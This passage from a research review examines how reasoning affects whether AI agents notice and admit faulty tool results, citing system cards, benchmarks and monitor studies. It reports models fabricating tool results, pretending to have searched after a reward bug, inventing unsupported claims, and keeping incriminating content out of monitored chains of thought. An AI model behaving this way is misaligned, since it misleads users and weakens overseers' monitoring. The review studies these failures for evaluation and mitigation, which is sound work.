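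The largest gains came on tests that closely resemble the new training tasks. On AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of unanswerable questions, failures fell by only about a sixth. The training may therefore have taught the model to recognise particular kinds of impossible task more than to admit ignorance in general.

OpenAI also had a monitor read the models' chains of thought in a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On an internal dataset, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of deceptive conversations. The flag rates cover many kinds of deception, some minor, so they aren't rates of invented tool results.

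In these experiments too, the model could see that the tools had failed. In training, OpenAI either disabled the tools or made them return error codes. The model had to report these failures, not discover that an apparently successful search had returned the wrong page.

### Honesty in later OpenAI models

The improvement didn't hold evenly in later models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, gives these deception rates for the thinking versions of two successors:

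| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Production traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

Every call to the browsing tool returned an error, so this was again a test of loud faults, and performance was stable. The missing-image results were much worse for GPT-5.2. OpenAI partly attributes this to prompts that demanded, for example, only an integer, so the model couldn't say that the image was missing without breaking the format. But the rate also rose by 20 points when the format was lenient, so strict instructions can't fully explain the result. A company that requires an agent to return only a number to another program might cause the same problem.

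Some of the rise in coding deception may be less serious. When the code GPT-5.2 was given didn't match the task, it tended to build the whole codebase from scratch. OpenAI describes this as unintended but arguably benign, since the model made a real attempt instead of falsely claiming success.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviours found in GPT-5.1. OpenAI attributes this to a training bug that accidentally rewarded superficial use of the web tool, according to a research post quoted by the forum commenter Jayjader. GPT-5.1 learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The quoted passage says this accounted for most of the model's deceptive behaviour at deployment.

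Because the tool call in this example was real, a program that checked only whether the model had used its browser would have missed the false impression that the model had looked something up. The example also suggests that specific mistakes in a reward can produce specific kinds of dishonesty, whether or not the model reasons for longer.

Later results are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test that replayed ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and found some deception rates higher than GPT-5.4's and others lower. Fabricated facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms.

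OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests designed to elicit false claims, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in both. One test gives a model a task that would normally require a search but makes the search tool unavailable. Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often. Both models were set to maximum reasoning effort, so high effort evidently doesn't prevent a model from admitting that a tool is missing.

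Future monitoring figures may be harder to interpret. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. A monitor that relies on the chain of thought could therefore report less deception even if the actual rate hasn't fallen. The search and coding tests avoid this problem because they examine the model's final message.

### From missing tools to silent faults

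Training a small Qwen2.5 model to reason before acting made it much more likely to invent or misuse tools than otherwise identical training without reasoning, which supports a causal claim for at least that model. The OpenAI results show that reasoning models don't inevitably do this. They don't contradict the experiment, because OpenAI rewarded admissions of failure and the SynTool training did not.

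Whether either kind of training affects silent faults is a separate question, but inventing data could undo the benefit of noticing a fault. An agent might correctly suspect that a sales table is missing half its rows, then invent the missing sales and give the user a fabricated total.

Training on broken tools may not help with truncated data either. Training is a stronger intervention than Kaynar and colleagues' instruction never to make up a value, but it faces the same obstacle, because an agent that thinks it has the whole table sees no failure to admit. A developer could add truncated tables to the impossible tasks and reward the model for reporting that rows were missing. The training would also need complete tables, with a reward for using them, so that the model doesn't learn to distrust every table.

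## Why the controlled comparisons disagree

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents gave more confident wrong answers when they acted without written reasoning, and Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed fewer faults than their instruct siblings. Both results can be right, because the experiments differ in four ways:

| | Kaynar and colleagues | Kraishan |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The same four agents with and without written reasoning | Reasoning models and their instruct siblings |
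| Silent fault | Mostly truncated data, on every call | One altered result, correct on the next call |
| Measure | Final answer | Written reaction to the tool result |
| Loud and silent faults | Broken down by fault | Combined when comparing siblings |

Whether reasoning appears to help or hurt could depend on which conditions are compared. Both experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5. Kaynar and colleagues had it write either a thought before each action or only the action. Kraishan turned its thinking feature on and off, but the system prompt told it to work step by step in both conditions, so with thinking off it could still reason about each result in its visible reply. Kraishan therefore had no condition without written reasoning, and Kaynar and colleagues didn't test whether a trained thinking phase adds anything to visible reasoning. A few written sentences could help an agent a lot, while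 more reasoning could add nothing or even hurt.

The choice of measure could also reverse the direction of the effect. When an agent corrects a bad value without comment, Kaynar and colleagues would count a correct answer, while Kraishan would count an unnoticed fault. If reasoning models do this more often than instruct models, they will look better in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment and worse in Kraishan's.

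Combining silent and loud faults could even hide an advantage for reasoning models on silent ones. With the usual mix of faults, reasoning models that were 5 points better on silent faults and 15 points worse on loud ones would still show roughly the deficit that Kraishan found. A model could often miss even explicit error messages, because it would count as missing a timeout if it tried another call without mentioning the timeout.

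The kind of silent fault is less likely to explain why longer reasoning helps in some comparisons and hurts in others. An altered value leaves fewer traces than truncated data, so longer reasoning should help less in catching it, but it's hard to see why longer reasoning would hurt.

### Noticing less or reporting less

A model may report fewer faults because it is worse at telling bad results from good ones, or because it needs stronger evidence before it says anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgment, separates these explanations. It needs two rates. The hit rate H is how often the model reports a problem when the result is wrong, and the false-alarm rate FA is how often it reports one when the result is right. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, a study of when models choose to act, give the standard formulas:

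d′ = z(H) − z(FA)
c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a rate into a normal score, the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. A rate of 50% has a score of 0, and a rate of 84% has a score of about 1. The sensitivity, d′, is the difference between the two scores, and it is zero when a model reports problems equally often with good and bad results. The criterion, c, is higher for a model more reluctant to report problems.

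Kraishan's pooled rates give these sensitivities:

Silent faults: z(58.8%) − z(26.8%) = 0.22 − (−0.62) = 0.84
Loud faults: z(91.3%) − z(26.8%) = 1.36 − (−0.62) = 1.98

An observer shown one good result and one faulty one would correctly pick out the faulty one about 72% of the time at a sensitivity of 0.84 and 92% of the time at 1.98. The false-alarm rate here is approximate because Kraishan measured it at the midpoint of fault-free trials, whereas silent faults usually came earlier, when the agent had seen less.

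Now take two invented models facing silent faults:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 27% | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Model B | 50% | 19% | 0.88 | 0.44 |

Model B reports ten points fewer faults, a gap about as large as Kraishan's, yet it is no worse at telling wrong results from right ones. It flags results less readily overall, so it also raises fewer false alarms. If reasoning models are like Model B, the finding that they "notice less" is weak evidence of how well they can detect wrong results.

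Real models can differ in this way. On a benchmark that tests when models call a tool, Dong and colleagues found that gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), which averages performance on cases that need a call and cases that don't. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

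The formula for d′ assumes that the model's evidence varies equally for good and bad results. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested that assumption on factual questions and found it false for all three models. If it held, the slope of z(H) against z(FA) would be 1, but for instruct models it was between 0.52 and 0.63. With a slope of 0.6, Model A would still have a 54% hit rate if it flagged fewer results and lowered its false alarm rate to 19%. Model B, at 50%, would be slightly less sensitive after all. A single pair of rates from each model can therefore rule out a large difference in sensitivity but not a small one.

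Kraishan's paper gives one false-alarm rate for all models together and doesn't break it down by model type. Anyone should be able to calculate the rates by type from the scored trials Kraishan has released, but they would be imprecise. The main experiment had 144 fault-free trials for each model type, and about 115 of those would count if the usual share qualified. With samples that small, a difference between 27% and 19% could easily be chance.

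In Kaynar and colleagues' study, agents that reasoned replaced some wrong answers with admissions of failure. They may have spotted more faults, or they may just have become more willing to give up. The researchers ran 360 fault-free trials in each condition but report outcomes only for the faulted ones, so there is no false-alarm rate here either.

Their data make it unlikely that reasoning simply made agents more reluctant to answer. Reasoning removed about a third of the confident wrong answers. If it had made agents withhold right answers at the same rate, the share of correct runs would have fallen from 45.5% to about 31%, but it stayed the same. The agents were therefore withholding mainly wrong answers, unless reasoning also produced enough new correct answers to offset a loss of roughly 15 percentage points.

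### What else differs between siblings

Training can change both a model's sensitivity and its criterion without changing how long it deliberates. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open-weight base models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions their developers had trained further to act as assistants. The models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The further training lowered sensitivity (d′) by an average of 0.34, even though simple classifiers could still read the right answer from the models' internal activity.

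In Kraishan's experiment, a loss of that size would lower d′ from 0.84 to 0.50. With false alarms fixed at 26.8%, the share of silent faults noticed would fall from 58.8% to about 45%. The comparison is loose, because judging authorship is a different task and instruct models differ from base models, but it shows that a 9-point gap between sibling models need not have anything to do with thinking.

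Further training can also help. Several base models did poorly when Laubrock asked them whether negated statements were true, and the further training fixed this. In another experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 labelled authorship judgments on news texts to otherwise identical training data. The model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but its judgments of chat messages came out backwards. So a small difference in training data, which a developer may never publish, can determine which of two related models appears better at such judgments.

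The criterion can move independently of sensitivity. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a given tool was wise, for example a humidifier in a very dry room. Of two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, which are the same size, one was too reluctant to approve an action and the other too ready. The researchers also altered a model's internal activity to make it readier to act, then trained the original to imitate the altered copy. In four models, this moved the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity.

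These results make the matched pairs weaker evidence about deliberation, especially for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, where the two models in each pair have different weights. They don't explain the result for the Claude pair, where the weights are the same.

### Where the agent thinks, and for how long

Even when the model stays the same, thinking doesn't have a consistent effect on agents. Żywot, Chen and de Rijke (2026), in *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?*, a study from January 2026, gave Qwen3 models 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires planning and tool use. One model played every role in turn: a planner, a web searcher, a programmer and a keeper of notes. The researchers turned thinking off, allowed it only for the planner or allowed it for every role. These are the percentages of correct answers:

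| Model | No thinking | Planner only | Every role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B-Instruct | 16.4 | 18.2 | 15.8 |
| 4B | 13.3 | 10.9 | 9.1 |
| 8B | 10.3 | 12.7 | 16.4 |
| 14B | 17.6 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| 32B | 25.5 | 20.6 | 23.0 |

Żywot and colleagues conclude that full thinking often hurts performance, partly because agents skip verification steps, and that planner-only thinking can help. The table only partly supports this. Planner-only thinking helped three of the five models and full thinking helped two; each hurt the rest. The averages across the models are almost identical, at 16.6%, 16.4% and 17.0%. The largest change from full thinking was ten questions, for the 8B model.

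The claim about skipped steps rests on individual examples. One question asked for the minimum number of phone towers needed to cover some houses along a road. Without thinking, the 32B model wrote a program and correctly answered 3. With thinking, it did the calculation within its reasoning and answered 0. Another question asked who was prime minister, in April 1977, of the first place mentioned in the Book of Esther. The model searched for the place but skipped the second search and named Iran's prime minister instead of India's.

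These agents omitted a tool call they needed, which is different from accepting a suspicious result, and the researchers planted no false results. Thinking still increased the total number of tool calls at every model size, and one agent made 15 searches without giving an answer. This increase resembles the extra activity in Kraishan's reasoning models, but it doesn't show whether the agents examined what the tools returned.

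*CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under complex constraints, found that most models did better with thinking on, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. In one case, Opus without thinking fixed a failed query by adjusting the query's parameters. With thinking, it changed several parameters at once on each attempt, got the combinations wrong and never found the answer. Testing a single model with thinking on and off, instead of comparing sibling models, therefore won't by itself make the experiments agree.

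The amount of thinking may matter as well. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests teams of models that must take the right actions on a simulated bomb. Its authors ran Qwen-3.8-Flash with thinking off, capped at 4,096 tokens and uncapped, for 216 episodes each:

| Thinking | Succeeded | Ended in a wrong action | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 44 | 97 | 75 |
| Capped | 66 | 109 | 41 |
| Uncapped | 129 | 27 | 60 |

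A modest, capped thinking budget mostly made teams act more often. Wrong actions rose slightly, though by no more than chance could explain, and fell sharply only when the model could think without a limit. Kraishan's reasoning models had 2,048 tokens, half the capped budget. That may have been enough to prompt another action but too little to examine the last result, although a bomb game and a booking system are very different tasks.

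*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found questions that models answered correctly with a small reasoning budget but incorrectly with a larger one, mostly at budgets of 1,024 tokens or more. A comparison at a single budget could test a model either before or after such a change.

### Recovering from errors without tools

The most favourable evidence for reasoning models in this group comes from tasks without tools. In August 2026, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined 15,282 written solutions by 15 small models. A judge model marked failures in each solution, such as an invalid inference or a misread question. The recovery rate is the share of solutions with at least one failure that still reached the right answer:

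| Benchmark | Thinking models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MATH-500 | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MathVista | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 | 11.1% | 24.5% |

On the first three benchmarks, which Nyandwi and colleagues describe as rewarding step-by-step computation, thinking models recovered 2.3 to 2.7 times as often as instruct models. On LogiQA2's logic questions, instruct models recovered more than twice as often as thinking models. The researchers say this is because LogiQA2 rewards quick recognition of an argument's form. That is plausible, but a reader who knew only that LogiQA2 tests logical reasoning would probably have predicted that thinking models would recover more often.

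This measure also overstates recovery, because the judge's list of failures includes lucky guesses, meaning right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and every lucky guess counts as a recovery. Still, among solutions with a failure, those in which the model corrected itself were right 39 percentage points more often than the others, so models probably did recover from some failures.

If these results carry over to agents, Kraishan's reasoning models should have recovered more often than their counterparts, but they didn't. The results may differ because the errors are in different places. A model can redo its own algebra but can't recalculate a value it had to look up.

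Nyandwi and colleagues also give a reason to distrust any measure based on voiced doubt. Thinking models expressed uncertainty in 25% to 85% of solutions, depending on the benchmark, compared with 4% to 28% for other models. In language models, solutions that expressed uncertainty were right 13.9 percentage points less often than those that didn't. Much of this gap exists because hard questions produce both doubt and errors. When the researchers compared repeated attempts at the same question by one thinking model, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the model expressed doubt.

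Prompting Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH-500 and from 58.4% to 46.3% on the maths questions in MMLU-Pro. Similarly, an agent that comments on more tool results may be no better at finding the wrong ones.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would use one model with fixed weights that can think after each tool result or have its thinking turned off. The experimenter would save a conversation when a tool replies and make two copies, one with the correct result and one with a wrong result of the same form. The model would continue from each copy at several thinking budgets, from none to unlimited. With thinking off, it would have to write its next tool call or answer directly, so it couldn't reason in the visible reply.

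Half of the conversations would give the model a way to check the result, such as a second call that returns the true value. The other half would offer no further tools, but an earlier message would contain a figure that conflicts with the wrong result. The experimenter would include both truncated tables and altered values and analyse them separately. For every trial, including those with correct results, the experimenter would record whether the model commented on the result, whether it checked and what it finally answered.

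The views described earlier predict different patterns. If longer reasoning helps a model catch errors, hits should rise with the reasoning budget while false alarms stay level or fall. If it only makes the model quicker to flag outputs, both should rise. If it adds actions but not checks, the number of tool calls should rise but sensitivity to errors should not. If it leads the model to justify wrong values, the model should adopt more of them as the budget grows, most clearly when it can't check them. Tool results invented by the model would need to be counted separately.

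Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose thinking raised the hit rate on silent faults from 59%, about the rate Kraishan found, to 69%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong results needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.59 × 0.41 + 0.69 × 0.31] / (0.69 − 0.59)² ≈ 360

That is enough to compare hit rates. Comparing sensitivities takes more trials, because the false-alarm rates are uncertain too. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 27%, the same improvement in hit rate would raise sensitivity (d′) by about 0.27, and detecting that change would take about 750 wrong results and 750 correct ones in each arm. Testing four budgets, each with and without a way to check, would then require 12,000 trials for each kind of fault.

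These figures hold only for independent trials, and repeated runs of the same task are far from independent. Kraishan had 374 trials with silent faults but only 24 tasks, and the 95% interval for the noticing rate runs from 45.7% to 71.2%, about as wide as 57 independent trials would give. Running every task at every budget would help, because differences in difficulty between tasks would then largely cancel out. But the experiment would still need hundreds of different tasks, since running the same 24 more often mainly makes the estimate for those 24 more precise.

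## Whether thinking can replace a second look at the data

Whether an agent needs a second look at a result depends on the kind of error. Thinking can expose a false value that conflicts with something the model knows or has read. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi asked Claude Sonnet 5 for the remainder when 84 × 86 + 16 is divided by 19, and their corrupted tool returned 0 instead of 1. Sonnet first answered 0, but when prompted to reconsider, it did the division in writing and rejected the tool's result.

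But suppose a tool returns a price it stored last week, $89 for a pair of headphones, and the shop has since raised it to $99. If the agent has seen no other price and no date, $89 fits everything it knows, so it could think for an hour and still not discover the increase.

This limit follows from where reasoning comes from. Let F be the event that the value is false, C everything the agent has to go on (its context and what it learned in training), and R the reasoning it writes. The model produces R from C and some randomness, without consulting the world, so for an ideal reasoner

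P(F | C, R) = P(F | C)

Real models often miss what C implies at first, and reasoning can bring them closer to it. In the remainder problem, P(F | C) is almost 1, and the model only has to do the division to find that out. For the headphones, P(F | C) is the share of such prices that are out of date. If the agent knows that its copy is a day old and that the shop changes its prices about once a week, that share is roughly one in seven. Reasoning can give the agent this estimate, which may lead it to check the price again, but reasoning can't produce the new price.

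The same limit applies to benchmarks of stale data. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), a study of memory systems for agents, makes the old and new versions of each fact identical except for the value that changed, so only their order of arrival shows which is current. In an earlier benchmark, some old facts carried a visible marker. Removing one such marker lowered the baseline systems' accuracy by up to 14 points, so those systems had been relying on it.

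Researchers run into the problem too. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tried to measure how often AI search services answer from old copies of public web pages. This worked for Anthropic's service, whose replies give the time it fetched each page. Answers from OpenAI, Google and xAI didn't show what the service had fetched or when, so the researchers couldn't confidently tell a stale answer from a wrong one. *ChurnBench* (2026) avoids this problem by logging every change to its data and looking up what was true when the agent retrieved it. An agent can't consult such a log, but if each result had a date, it could reason about whether the result was stale.

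### The same false number, with and without a contradiction

A small experiment by Tao and Yin comes close to testing the limit directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 24 questions about three public datasets, on penguins, cars and bike hire. Each query returned its result three times, once as a number and twice as text in different formats. The experimenters falsified results by multiplying them by 0.75 or 1.25.

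When only the number was changed and both text versions were correct, Haiku answered 20 of the 24 questions correctly. When all three were changed to the same false value, it gave that value every time. In both conditions, Haiku had the same general warning that outputs might be inaccurate, and it could have read the raw rows or run a different calculation. Haiku may sometimes have used a correct text version without noticing the conflict, but its reasoning did not correct the false value when all three matched.

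The experimenters then gave Haiku a second chance at the 24 questions it had got wrong with all three versions changed. It either reviewed its earlier transcript or started again with no memory of it. In both cases they supplied a fresh result for the same query, and they ran each combination twice per question:

| Fresh result | Correct after review | Correct after restart |
|---|---|---|
| True | 47 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
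| False again | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The only failure with true data was a review that ran out of steps while paging through raw values. With false data, 46 of the 48 reviews gave the false number, and the other two rescaled it a second time and got a different wrong answer. A review's accuracy depended on the evidence supplied with it. The experimenters provided that evidence, so the test can't show whether Haiku would have sought it. But when the fresh result was false, Haiku never obtained another by a different route.

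### Whether agents go back to the source

Zhang and colleagues gave agents the choice. They replayed a recorded e-commerce workflow up to a chosen point and then let an agent take over for up to 25 steps. They prepared 167 such points in three matched versions: one with the correct value, one with a plausible false value and one with a visible failure. Calling the source tool again with the right request returned the true value. The table gives the range across ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5:

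| | Correct value | Silent error | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 72–83% | 28–40% | 51–56% |
| Noticed a problem | – | 21–34% | 47–59% |

Every model did better with no value than with a false one. A language model judged task success more strictly than people did. In a sample of 100 runs, it accepted 69 final answers, while a majority of human raters accepted 89. The true success rates are therefore probably higher, but the same judge scored all three versions, so its strictness is less likely to explain the drop after silent errors.

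Agents called the source tool again in only 147 of 1,575 runs with a silent error, or about 9%. When agents noticed the error, their success rate was 0.655 if they called the tool again and 0.387 if they didn't. The average for all silent-error runs was about 0.33, only slightly below 0.387, so noticing the error helped little unless the agent called the tool again.

Many agents in the lower group did more than think, because a run counted as noticing only if the agent also took some remedial action, such as consulting another tool. The agents also chose when to call the source again. They may have done so more often on easier tasks, in which case the 27-point gap overstates the benefit.

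Agents noticed 34% of numbers that had moved into a neighbouring range, but only 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because an agent can compare a number directly with a fresh reply from the tool, but can notice a wrong category only by considering the rest of the context.

In one run, GLM-5.2 had to decide whether a user belonged in the finance or the pet category. The request mentioned an interest in news about CATL, a Chinese battery maker, and in earning extra income with AI. But the user had spent a long time on an article about stocks that a corrupted record listed as being about cats. GLM-5.2 looked up the user's short videos and found comedy and daily life. It took the lack of finance videos as support for the pet category and recommended cat litter. The agent had enough evidence to doubt the record before it made any tool calls.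 It reasoned and gathered more data, but it didn't test the record or its own conclusion.

### Losing the evidence after finding it

About a third of the agents that noticed an error and called the source again still failed. In 60 of the 147 runs with a second call, the tool's latest reply matched neither the true value nor the false one. Zhang and colleagues searched these runs for cases where the agent had obtained usable evidence and still failed. They describe three patterns but don't say how common each was.

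In "reasoning overwrite", the agent first uses the recovered evidence but later replaces it with an assumption. In one case, Qwen3.6-35B had to find the last comment from the opening warm-up of a live stream and judge its tone. A false tool result had shifted the start and end times by 140 seconds. A later call failed because it lacked an identifier, and while fixing it the agent restored the correct times from the user's request and then fetched the right comments. But when another tool returned no information about the stages of the stream, the agent assumed that a warm-up lasts ten minutes and chose a much earlier comment.

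The agent recovered here because it hit an explicit error, not because it suspected the times were wrong. Its reasoning then undid the recovery. The assumption it made wasn't absurd, since the correct interval lasts about an hour, which is long for an opening warm-up, so the task may be partly to blame.

In "lossy selection", the agent alters the recovered evidence while choosing from it. For example, one agent retrieved two groups of topics and merged them instead of picking one as instructed. In "unsupported synthesis", the agent uses the corrected value but adds claims that no tool supplied, such as how long a user watched a video. The user would then receive a recommendation in the right category but with invented reasons.

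Zhang and colleagues also tried to prompt more scrutiny with their State Checker, which tells the model to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable and to consider verifying it before use. They tested it with three models on about half of the silent errors. All three noticed more errors, whereas Kraishan's one-line request for a check had barely changed how often models noticed errors. The three models also called the source again more often, and GLM-5.2's rate of second calls more than tripled. Task success rose much less, and Opus 4.8's didn't rise at all.

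### Why a plain second attempt does so well

If looking again is what matters, an agent might benefit from doing the whole task twice, even without being told to be suspicious. Tao and Yin tested this on ToxicBench, their benchmark for data-analysis agents. Its main evaluation has 118 tasks on small tables of sales, stock, campaigns and clinics. Tao and Yin let each tool run normally, then altered its output but not the tables.

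A GPT model's success rate fell in three frameworks for building agents, from 99% to 67% in LangGraph, from 98% to 59% in smolagents and from 92% to 66% in AutoGen. These figures include the 14% to 26% of runs in which the agent never called an affected tool, so the drops understate the effect on agents that did receive a false result.

Tao and Yin report two ways in which agents adopted the false tool outputs they received: "blind compliance", without a check or a stated doubt, and "validated poison adoption", after a check. A check is a new tool call that produces relevant evidence, so merely saying "verified" doesn't count. But a check counts even if it returns more false data, so a high checking rate doesn't mean that agents saw correct data.

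They then compared four ways of running Claude Haiku 4.5 in LangGraph when one result was false:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 89% |
| Two ordinary runs, keeping the second answer | 100% |
| A second run that verifies the first answer | 90% |
| Two runs with a checklist, the second verifying the first | 97% |

The plain second attempt did best because the experimenters altered only the first eligible result across both runs. A second run would therefore usually get unaltered data, whether or not it was looking for errors. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows might credit the checklist with an 8-point gain, even though simply repeating the task produced a larger one.

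The automatic scores for the two verifying methods may be too low. On 20 tasks, ten from the same 118 and ten new, the second run that verifies the first answer scored 80% with the automatic scorer but 100% with human annotators, the same as the plain second attempt. Passing on the first answer could also bias the second run toward it, but with scoring errors that large, the 90% is weak evidence that it did.

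### Four policies on the same mathematics problems

Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi compared compulsory and optional checks on 31 problems. Besides the two conditions described earlier, no verification step and compulsory reconsideration, they tested two optional tools. One sent the problem and a disputed result to a fresh copy of the model, which didn't see the agent's reasoning. The other tested the result with a different mathematical operation, for example by substituting a claimed root back into the equation. False distrust is the share of uncorrupted problems on which the agent wrongly flagged a correct tool output, and it was the same for both models:

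| Policy | Haiku 4.5, corrupted | Sonnet 5, corrupted | False distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification step | 72.4% | 81.5% | not applicable |
| Compulsory reconsideration | 100% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 79.3% | 80.0% | 0% |
| Optional structural check | 79.3% | 84.6% | 0% |

The optional tools did little for accuracy, mainly because agents rarely used them. Agents called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 corrupted trials and the structural check in 19 of 55. When they did use a tool, they nearly always reached the right answer, but they may have asked for help mostly when the error was already obvious. The experiment can't show how well either tool would work if agents had to use it every time.

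In these trials, thinking could replace a second look at the data when the model could derive the answer itself. Haiku had to integrate 4x² from 1 to 3, and the tool returned 156/5. Haiku didn't use the available structural check, but it worked out the integral by hand, got the correct answer of 104/3 and rejected the tool's result. Across both models, there were five trials with corrupted tool output in which the model was required to reconsider and made no further tool call. All five ended with the correct answer. Five trials are few, though, and neither model could have worked out the price of the headphones by reasoning alone.

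Even then, an agent may do most of the reasoning needed to catch an error and still accept the tool's output. In one run of the remainder problem, Sonnet correctly calculated 7,240 but then repeated the tool's wrong answer, that dividing it by 19 leaves a remainder of 0. The fresh reviewer was available, but Sonnet didn't call it.

### When the check has the same fault

A second look helps only if it brings different evidence. Tao and Yin tested this by also corrupting later results, with probabilities from 25% to 100%. When every later result was corrupted, the agents that received false data checked it in 90% to 100% of runs, depending on the method and type of task. None adopted a false value without checking, but they adopted one after checking in 3% to 38% of runs.

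Across all the probabilities, 101 of the 1,054 runs in which the agent received false data ended this way. In 78 of them, every relevant check also returned something false. The other 23 included at least one unaltered result, but the scorer found the correct answer in such a result in only one run. So these agents mostly lacked good evidence, and there is little sign that they saw the correct answer and argued themselves out of it. They also had no independent source to consult, because every check used the same tables.

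Kaynar and colleagues faced a similar problem when they built a monitor to catch confident wrong answers. In an early version, a language model judged whether the agent had fabricated its final answer. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. The monitor could read everything the agent had done, but it had no new evidence about whether the data were true.

They therefore moved most of the final check into ordinary code. The program first looks for the answer's main figures in the tool outputs. If the answer is a total, average or count, the program recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved. If the answer states no figure, the program asks for one. A language model then checks only whether the agent has answered a different question from the one asked. The agent can revise a rejected answer once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also follows the run and can advise the agent,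 but only after an error has appeared.

The full monitor cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. On truncated data, it cut confident wrong answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the language model's part of the final check, the rate of confident wrong answers was 13.4% overall but 40.7% on truncated data, slightly worse than with no monitor, so the gains on truncated data can't be credited to the code.

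Code can miss a truncated table. One agent correctly added up half of the rows and got a revenue total of $32,000, and a program that recalculates the total from those rows will get the same figure. The supervising model had no error to react to, and the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data. To catch the fault, the monitor would have needed information from outside the agent's evidence, such as an independent count of the rows.

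### Changing how long the model thinks

None of these experiments isolates the effect of extended reasoning. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary it. Tao and Yin ran their Qwen model only with thinking off, and their second runs added new evidence along with more reasoning. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi's compulsory reconsideration also combined the two, since it usually led to another tool call. Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning in a separate run that had no monitor. Two other studies did vary the amount of thinking while agents could gather evidence.

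*Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) tested agents on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. A search returned short snippets, and the agent could take a second look by opening the full passages before answering. On each of three datasets, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the same 1,000 questions with thinking off and with a budget of 1,024 thinking tokens. With thinking on, it skipped the second look more often. The share of questions it answered without opening any passage rose by 5.7, 24.8 and 42.6 percentage points, and it got 44, 67 and 73 fewer answers right.

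By contrast, raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from minimal to medium cut the odds of a wrong answer given without adequate reading by 78%. Roh and Han also tried a rule that rejected any answer until the agent had opened a passage. The rule raised accuracy by 3.2 to 9.4 points at minimal effort. At medium effort it didn't help on any dataset, and it lowered accuracy by 7 points on one because agents ran out of steps. So with more effort, GPT-5-mini seems to have opened passages without being forced to. But the snippets were genuine, so neither result shows how thinking affects an agent whose search tool has returned something false.

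The other study did give agents a flawed tool. In *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), agents measured how well a material conducts and stores heat. Each agent received one set of heating data, could request up to four more experiments, and then fitted a simulator to the data. In 38 tasks, the simulator silently left out some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample. The simulator could match the data almost perfectly and still give a conductivity 12% too low.

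For each property, the agent had to give a range that it was 95% sure contained the true value. The table shows how often the ranges did contain it, at a lower and a higher reasoning setting, with the median length of everything the model wrote:

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 97% | 3,500 → 47,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 89% | 2,700 → 86,100 |
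| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 90% | 7,400 → 95,800 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 80% | 99% | 2,800 → 20,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 100% | 3,300 → 19,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 45% | 8,200 → 12,200 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 21% | 800 → 8,200 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 17% | 15,900 → 20,000 |

This is the best evidence that longer reasoning can help an agent avoid being misled by a silently flawed tool, and it applies to the newest models. Wider ranges don't fully explain the improvement, because a score that penalises width improved too. However, length alone was not enough. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 70,000 tokens per task at its default setting, but its ranges contained the truth only 38% of the time.

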